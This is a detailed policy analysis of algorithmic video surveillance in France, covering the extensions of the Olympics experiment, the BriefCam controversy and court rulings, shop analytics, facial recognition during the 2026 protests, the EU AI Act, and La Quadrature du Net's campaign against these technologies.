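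Arithmetic helps explain why results can vary so much between event types. Suppose, with invented figures, that cameras in a station film 20,000 bags in a day, and that travellers abandon 10 of them. The software detects 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags one in 200 of the other bags, a seemingly low error rate that produces about 100 false alerts.

- Useful alerts: 9
- False alarms: 19,990 ÷ 200, or about 100
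- Share of alerts that are useful: 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%

For half of the alerts to be useful, the software could wrongly flag only about one bag in 2,200, because ordinary luggage is so much more common than abandoned luggage. A closed tunnel is an easier case. Hardly anyone should be there, so almost any person the software correctly detects is worth checking.

Software can still be useful when only a low share of its alerts are. An operator who can dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the screen may accept eleven of them for each real find. The same ratio is a serious problem if staff have to walk over and check, or if they start to ignore the alerts. An overall percentage for the software would therefore be of little help in deciding whether a town or a station should use it.

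### Struck down, then renewed

Soon after the evaluation, Parliament amended a bill on public transport security to include an extension to 31 December 2027. The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on 24 April 2025. The constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the bill it amends, and the judges found none. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the decision soon afterwards in a submission on another law.

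The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, not the software's merits, so the government only needed a more suitable bill. It still delayed the renewal. The original authorisation had expired on 31 March 2025, and Parliament did not finally adopt a new one until 5 February 2026, more than ten months later.

That new authorisation came in the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. It reopened the experiment on the same terms until 31 December 2027, with a new evaluation report due by 30 September 2027. According to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, one deputy told the law committee that the 2024 Games had shown how time could run short, and gave algorithmic video surveillance as an example. This is a fair argument for a second trial, but the authorisation is due to end more than two years before the Games meant to justify it, and La Quadrature du Net calls the Games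 a pretext.

The Conseil d'État had supported the renewal in May 2025. It considered that repeating the experiment under the same strict rules was an adequate response to the mixed evaluation and would let Parliament decide afterwards whether to abandon the technique or make it permanent.

### How the RIPOST extension came back

On 12 February 2026, a week after Parliament adopted the Olympics law and before the second trial had produced results, the government sent the Conseil d'État a draft bill on everyday security, which became the RIPOST law. The version that the Conseil d'État examined in March widened the experiment and extended it again, to 31 December 2030.

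The Conseil d'État accepted this too, reasoning that the 2030 Games justified the longer period and that more time would allow a better evaluation, especially as the wider scope introduced new parameters. It stressed that facial recognition remained prohibited and that the software could still detect only predetermined events. But it noted that the new sites could include places where people worship, demonstrate or express their opinions.

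In the same opinion, the Conseil d'État, acting as the government's legal adviser, warned of a general pattern in security law. It wrote that legislators justify restrictions on liberty by citing exceptional circumstances, terrorism or very serious crime, and later make them permanent or extend them in stages to other threats. This is close to what the campaigners call the ratchet effect. The Conseil d'État offered to help with an overall review.

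The Senate went further than the government and extended the experiment to public roads to detect "motor rodeos" (dangerous stunt riding and driving), according to another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. In June the Assembly's law committee deleted the whole article, then numbered 19. In *Amendement N° CL513*, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) opposed both the later end date and the wider scope. In *Amendement N° CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued on behalf of the Socialist group that evaluations had shown the software to be ineffective.

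In France, the full chamber can use an amendment to restore an article that a committee has deleted. The government proposed doing so on 2 July, and the Assembly voted for it. The restored version left out the Senate's addition on motor rodeos.

The government argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) that the purposes of the software remained strictly the same. It wanted to test the software more often and in more varied situations, such as an international summit or a tourist site, to inform the final evaluation. Two senators, Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, had recommended this wider scope after reviewing the 2023 law.

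This argument has some merit, since a trial limited to big events can't show whether the software works in a busy square on an ordinary day. But the same reasoning could justify almost any expansion, because the software is untested in every new place. A government mainly interested in evidence could have chosen a few sites, published the criteria for success and kept the 2027 deadline.

### What article 50 changed

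Parliament adopted the law in July, and the article became article 50. On 14 August 2026 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law and struck down several provisions, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 50 remained in the law.

Besides the later end date, the main change is that the software is no longer limited to events. The authorities can also use it in and around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of sites.

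La Quadrature du Net reports that an authorisation can now last up to three months and that the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The version that the Assembly restored in July applied the three-month limit only to sites exposed by exceptional circumstances. At permanently exposed sites, the software could run for as long as the cameras' permit lasted. If the limit now covers both kinds of site, the final negotiations between the two chambers tightened the text, but repeated renewals could still allow almost permanent use at permanently exposed sites.

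The list of sites matters more than the time limit, because ten named sites would be a modest extension of the experiment, while a list covering every large station and shopping street would be close to general use. In March 2026 the CNIL asked the minister to individually justify each site that is not permanently exposed, rather than cite a general category, and the Conseil d'État endorsed this. By 9 September the minister had still not published the list. La Quadrature du Net also wanted to know which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would return.

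The campaigners' prediction of January 2023 has so far proved correct. The state did not give up the software after 2025, except during the months when it had no valid law, and a Senate bill of May 2026 would make its use general. Parliament has also extended the system twice as an experiment without making it permanent. Each extension allows Parliament to postpone weighing the software's effectiveness against the intrusion into privacy, which the 2023 decision required it to do before passing a permanent law.

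## Police and municipal software outside the Olympics law, 2020–2026

The Olympics law and its extensions cover only live detection. The national police had been buying software to search recorded footage since 2015, and many towns bought it too, often without announcing it. Much of the legal argument since then has been about whether this use also required Parliament's permission.

### What BriefCam does

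BriefCam is an Israeli company that Canon bought in 2018. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025), which later ruled on its software, describes three modules. "Review" searches and condenses recordings, "Research" turns them into statistics, and "Respond" sends alerts. In Review, an officer can filter people by appearance or movement, look for similar-looking people on other cameras and adjust how close the match must be. Review also includes facial recognition.

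Live alerts from street cameras need a specific law, but for searches of archived footage the authorities rely on an older part of the code of criminal procedure. It covers "judicial matching software", which helps investigators connect information from different cases. According to the CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024), only officers with criminal investigation powers may use such software, and the magistrate in charge of the case must authorise each use. In a formal notice, the CNIL (2024) reminded the interior ministry that the police must also send it a compliance statement and an impact assessment beforehand.

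### The Disclose investigation

On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported, drawing on internal ministry documents, that the national police had been using BriefCam for eight years without declaring it (*The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*). The police first tried the software in Seine-et-Marne in 2015 and extended it to several other départements in 2017. In late 2020 a police official wrote that, since nobody had declared the tool, "it seems preferable not to talk about it". By May 2023 the national police leadership had still not carried out an impact assessment or notified the CNIL.

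In the most serious allegation, an unnamed police source said that officers "actively used" the facial recognition function without any judicial request. BriefCam's European sales director told Disclose that the company had very little information on how such clients used its product.

Gérald Darmanin, then interior minister, asked for an internal inquiry within a week. In *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024), from three ministry inspectorates, counted only 57 working licences. They found that officers rarely used the software, mainly because few knew it existed. BriefCam had added facial recognition in November 2018, after the first purchases. The inspectors learned of one investigation in which officers had used facial recognition. It led to no suspects, and the inspectors contrasted this single case with the claim of active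 use.

The inspectors could not really test that claim. The software's logs disappear after 365 days and don't show which functions an officer used, so Duthe and colleagues relied on what the police services told them. They were certain of the services' good faith, but an officer who had run an illegal search had an obvious reason not to mention it. The only evidence against the claim comes from one anonymous source. With so few licences, illegal use on a massive scale seems unlikely, but there could easily have been more than one case.

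The CNIL inspected four ministry services and published its conclusions in December 2024. It found no operational use of live analysis on public roads and learned of the same single use of facial recognition. It considered archive search lawful in criminal investigations. However, the ministry had applied the rules on matching software only since 2023, and some compliance statements were late or missing. The CNIL ordered the ministry to send the missing documents and to remove or restrict the facial recognition function. The ministry promised to comply, according to Biometric Update's *Discrepancy in enforcement between biometric data protection in public private sectors*.

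The CNIL also inspected eight towns and sent formal notices to six. It found no facial recognition, but some towns used software to detect parking offences or gatherings, a use the law does not allow. It accepted that a town could use archive search to answer a judicial request, for example to find a number plate, if the search was necessary and the system secure. Municipal police officers could not run such searches on their own initiative.

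### The Moirans case

Moirans, a small town in Isère, had about fifty cameras. According to the forum thread *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, a resident found the town listed among BriefCam's customers in an industry guide and was astonished, because no council meeting had mentioned automated analysis. The resident asked for the town's records in July 2020. In August 2021, while the town was still resisting release of the manual, the resident and La Quadrature du Net asked the Grenoble administrative court to annul the decision to use the software.

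The town replied that there was no decision that could be annulled, and that anyone unhappy with the contract should have challenged it within two months of its publication in 2018. It also argued that it was not processing personal data, because it had no licence for facial recognition and had not activated the Research and Respond modules.

Much the same obstacles had defeated the campaigners in Marseille, but they did not stop the Moirans case. The contract in Moirans specified only software to control the cameras and mask parts of the image. The town had then installed BriefCam without any formal decision, so the judges inferred one from letters, minutes and a CNIL inspection report. They also accepted that a national association could challenge a local decision that raised wider questions about civil liberties.

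The CNIL's inspectors had found that the software analysed recordings from 38 cameras. The municipal police used it mainly in cases of dumped rubbish and vandalism, and to read number plates. The town also used it for the gendarmerie, under an agreement with the state.

A few days before the hearing in December 2024, the CNIL told the court that towns could use archive search to answer judicial requests. The court postponed the hearing so that the claimants could respond. In *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*, their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2025), applied the campaign's broad reading of biometric data to BriefCam's filters for clothing, sex and movement, which can single out one person in a crowd. He added that a town may only hand over its footage, because deciding which images matter is part of a criminal investigation, which towns have no power to conduct.

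Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also pointed out that the code allows matching software for information on offenders' "modes opératoires", the ways they commit crimes. This is the best argument against the CNIL's position, and it applies to the national police too. A search for everyone in a red jacket shows an investigator where people went but little about how anyone commits burglaries.

On 24 January 2025 the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble annulled Moirans's decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam immediately. The judges relied on the Conseil constitutionnel's 2023 reasoning that systematic automated analysis requires special safeguards. Moirans had none, as it had not defined a specific purpose, limited the data, area or duration, or informed the public. The prefect had authorised cameras but not algorithms. Having found this, the judges did not rule on the other arguments, including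 those on biometric data and on towns' lack of investigative powers.

The court stopped every use of BriefCam in Moirans, including for the gendarmerie, because the town had adopted no rules. It did not decide whether a town with proper rules could use BriefCam to answer a judicial request. La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* therefore overstates the ruling when it presents it as directly contradicting the CNIL and as finding the software illegal even in judicial investigations.

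The order binds only Moirans. Residents of other towns can cite its reasoning in court, and it should work well wherever a council installed the software as casually as Moirans did. If a more careful council adopted a written purpose and limits, opponents would need the arguments that the judges did not rule on. *La vidéoprotection* (Delescluse and Conerardy, 2026), a legal guide for mayors, still advised in May 2026 that archive search was lawful when strictly necessary to answer a judicial request.

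In a second case, La Quadrature du Net challenged the town's video surveillance itself. The Grenoble court rejected the challenge at the end of 2024, and the association appealed to Lyon, according to its report for that year.

### Parked cars in Nice

The broadest ruling on municipal software came from a case brought by the city of Nice, not by La Quadrature du Net. Nice wanted software to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the CNIL concluded that current law did not permit this, and the city asked the Conseil d'État to overturn that opinion.

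Nice argued that the internal security code already lets towns film public roads to protect public buildings, detect traffic offences and prevent attacks, and that the software was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026) rejected both arguments. It held that permission to install cameras does not cover systematic algorithmic analysis of their images, and that no other provision authorised the city's plan. The software needed a basis in French law regardless of its classification under EU law.

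This ruling carries more weight than the one on Moirans because it comes from the highest administrative court and does not depend on a town's poor paperwork. Opponents can also use it without having to argue about biometric data. If a town needs a specific law to detect a badly parked car, it surely needs one to detect a person loitering. However, the case concerned live analysis. A town that searches recordings for the police would rely on the code of criminal procedure instead, which the Conseil d'État did not discuss.

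### Abandoned luggage and Prevent PCP

The campaigners also investigate the companies that sell the software and the transport operators that test it. In May 2024 they filed a complaint with the CNIL against Prevent PCP, an EU-subsidised project to detect abandoned luggage in large stations. The participants included the SNCF, the RATP and two technology companies, Atos and ChapsVision. The Technopolice group in Marseille had uncovered the information behind the complaint. According to La Quadrature du Net, the tests had been running for months at the Gare du Nord and the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and more recently at Marseille-Saint-Charles.

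The Olympics law permits alerts about abandoned objects, but only under its conditions, and the association says that Prevent PCP had no legal basis. The software also identifies and tracks the luggage's owner, so staff can presumably find out who left a bag and where that person went. This is much closer to biometric identification than an alert about a bag alone.

La Quadrature du Net accused the four participants of hypocrisy because they were also taking part in the official Olympics experiment. The criticism is a good one, since an experiment with strict safeguards is less reassuring if the same companies are testing a more intrusive product in the same stations without those safeguards. The association's account of its surveillance work in 2025 mentions no decision on the complaint.

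Document requests had revealed little about where the authorities used the software, so the association also built a search engine, Attrap, for prefects' orders. Prefects must publish these orders but scatter them across long official bulletins. In April 2024 an early version of Attrap found the first authorisations under the Olympics law.

### "Pas de VSA dans ma ville"

In 2024 La Quadrature du Net launched a campaign called "Pas de VSA dans ma ville" ("No algorithmic video surveillance in my town"), which encouraged residents to question their elected representatives. In a template letter to mayors, La Quadrature du Net (2024) says that towns have bought the software largely to look modern and to appear to be acting on security, and objects that it treats every resident as a permanent suspect.

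La Quadrature du Net describes the campaign's momentum by the end of the year as "real, albeit still limited". The campaign led to new local groups in Lyon and the Paris area and drew a lot of press coverage, but the association admits that it struggled to mobilise people on the ground. It does not name any town that gave up the software as a result.

There is no obvious sign that the campaign influenced the March 2026 municipal elections either. Some candidates wanted artificial intelligence to help direct the municipal police and to watch for dumped rubbish and the first signs of fires, according to *Municipales 2026 Investir dans l'IA et dans les citoyens* (2026), a review by the think tank Le Laboratoire de la République. Candidates with a tough line on security proposed more cameras and more analysis. If they meant live analysis of street cameras, most of this would have been illegal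 under the Nice ruling, issued less than two months earlier.

### Software in shops

Shops use similar software to analyse customers' movements, and the French company Veesion is one of the main suppliers. La Quadrature du Net says that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have declared this software illegal, but that shops continue to install it on a massive scale. The group advises customers who see a notice about the software to object to the manager and complain to the CNIL.

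Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, introduced a bill to legalise the software. The bill stalled, so Midy tried to add its contents to the RIPOST law in 2026, but the joint committee of the two chambers dropped the amendment.

Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have given the shop bill safeguards modelled on the Olympics experiment, including a decree reviewed by the CNIL, training for staff who see the alerts and a public evaluation. These safeguards are sensible, but Parliament designed them for an experiment justified by the risk of terrorism or serious violence at events, and extending them to shops would drop that justification.

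### Facial recognition and the 2026 protests

The argument over BriefCam's facial recognition function concerned one confirmed use, while the police were openly using facial recognition on a far larger scale through the TAJ, their criminal records file. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) cites a count by Disclose of up to a million uses in 2024. The association's earlier figure was 1,600 uses a day, or just under 600,000 a year, so if the two counts are comparable, use had risen by up to 70%. Removing the function from BriefCam therefore does very little to limit facial recognition in France.

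A TAJ search can only find people whose photographs are already in the file, but that includes people who were questioned by police and never prosecuted.

In June 2023 the Senate tried to go further by adopting a bill on biometric recognition in public space. La Quadrature du Net describes the bill as a three-year experiment with facial recognition on surveillance cameras, and says the government responded that it was "too soon". The association thinks this response was tactical and that ministers preferred to legalise the technology in small steps. That is plausible, given Cédric O's earlier enthusiasm for trials, but ministers may also have thought the bill went too far.

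In autumn 2026 a protest movement that had started in high schools spread and merged with one against the cost of living. The police had footage from street cameras, shops and drones, and thousands of videos that protesters had posted. Darmanin, by then justice minister, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify participants, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026).

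It matters whether "participants" means everyone who marched or only people suspected of an offence. The police may use the TAJ to look for someone filmed setting fire to a car, because they are investigating a crime. Attending a lawful demonstration is not a crime, but protesters can't know in advance how the police will use a video, so some may stay at home.

La Quadrature du Net responded by republishing its case for a complete ban. The group argues that facial recognition turns the face into a barcode and creates a permanent identity check, and it places the technology in a long history of measuring bodies to control people. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon of the Paris police proposed a system for identifying people by their bodily measurements. From 1912 France required people with no fixed residence to carry booklets recording these measurements, and the Vichy government later extended identity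 cards to the general population.

Governments have often used identification against minorities and opponents. That history doesn't by itself justify a ban, since France kept identity cards after Vichy and few people now want to abolish them. The comparison with a permanent identity check is more persuasive. An officer has to stop people to see their identity cards, so they know they are being checked, whereas a camera can record thousands of faces without anyone noticing.

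### What the EU's AI Act changes

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans the police from using live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to allow them.

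France has no such law for its streets, so the exceptions change nothing there for now. But they list uses that a future government could authorize under EU law.

The Act classes facial recognition on recordings as high-risk rather than banning it, and sets conditions, including a link to a criminal offence or investigation, so TAJ searches can continue. It bans software that uses only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime, but not tools such as PAVED, which predict where crimes will happen.

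La Quadrature du Net had pushed for stricter rules as a member of Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European groups that called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The coalition's petition to the European Commission fell far short of the million signatures it needed. By the time the EU adopted the Act, the association was no longer giving it much attention. It says it did not follow the Act in detail and published only two articles on it. The association rejects any attempt to improve the rules on facial recognition and wants the technology banned outright, which leaves little room for a compromise like the Act.

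### Objections to the campaign

The officials who answered the revelations about BriefCam mostly disputed facts and law. Duthe and colleagues called facial recognition in BriefCam a "false problem" and headed their discussion "from fantasy to reality". They were responding to an investigation by Disclose, for which La Quadrature du Net had supplied the user manual. The inspectors were probably right that the function was not central to police work. But they also found that the ministry had taken eight years to establish the software's legal status, which suggests that journalists and campaigners had some reason to worry.

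The campaign's absolutism is a more serious problem, because it rejects every police use and so has little to offer a mayor who is willing to accept strict limits. The CNIL and the courts judge each use separately, which can produce sensible distinctions, such as between counting cyclists and following a person. The campaigners reply that limited legalisation is a "small steps" strategy that spreads the technology and prevents a proper public debate. This reply is stronger than it was in 2023 because the Olympics experiment has since been extended twice, but the campaigners could still say which uses they consider worst without endorsing the others.

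La Quadrature du Net put most of its effort in 2024 into the public campaign because, by its own account, it had found political decisions so hard to influence. In its report for 2025, it again mentioned the difficulty of getting critical views heard. Early that year, Parliament was considering a major bill on drug trafficking and the transport bill that extended the Olympics experiment. La Quadrature du Net did not have the resources to campaign against both, so it concentrated on the drug trafficking bill and only published an analysis of the transport bill. Parliament passed most of the measures the group had campaigned against, while the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on procedural grounds.
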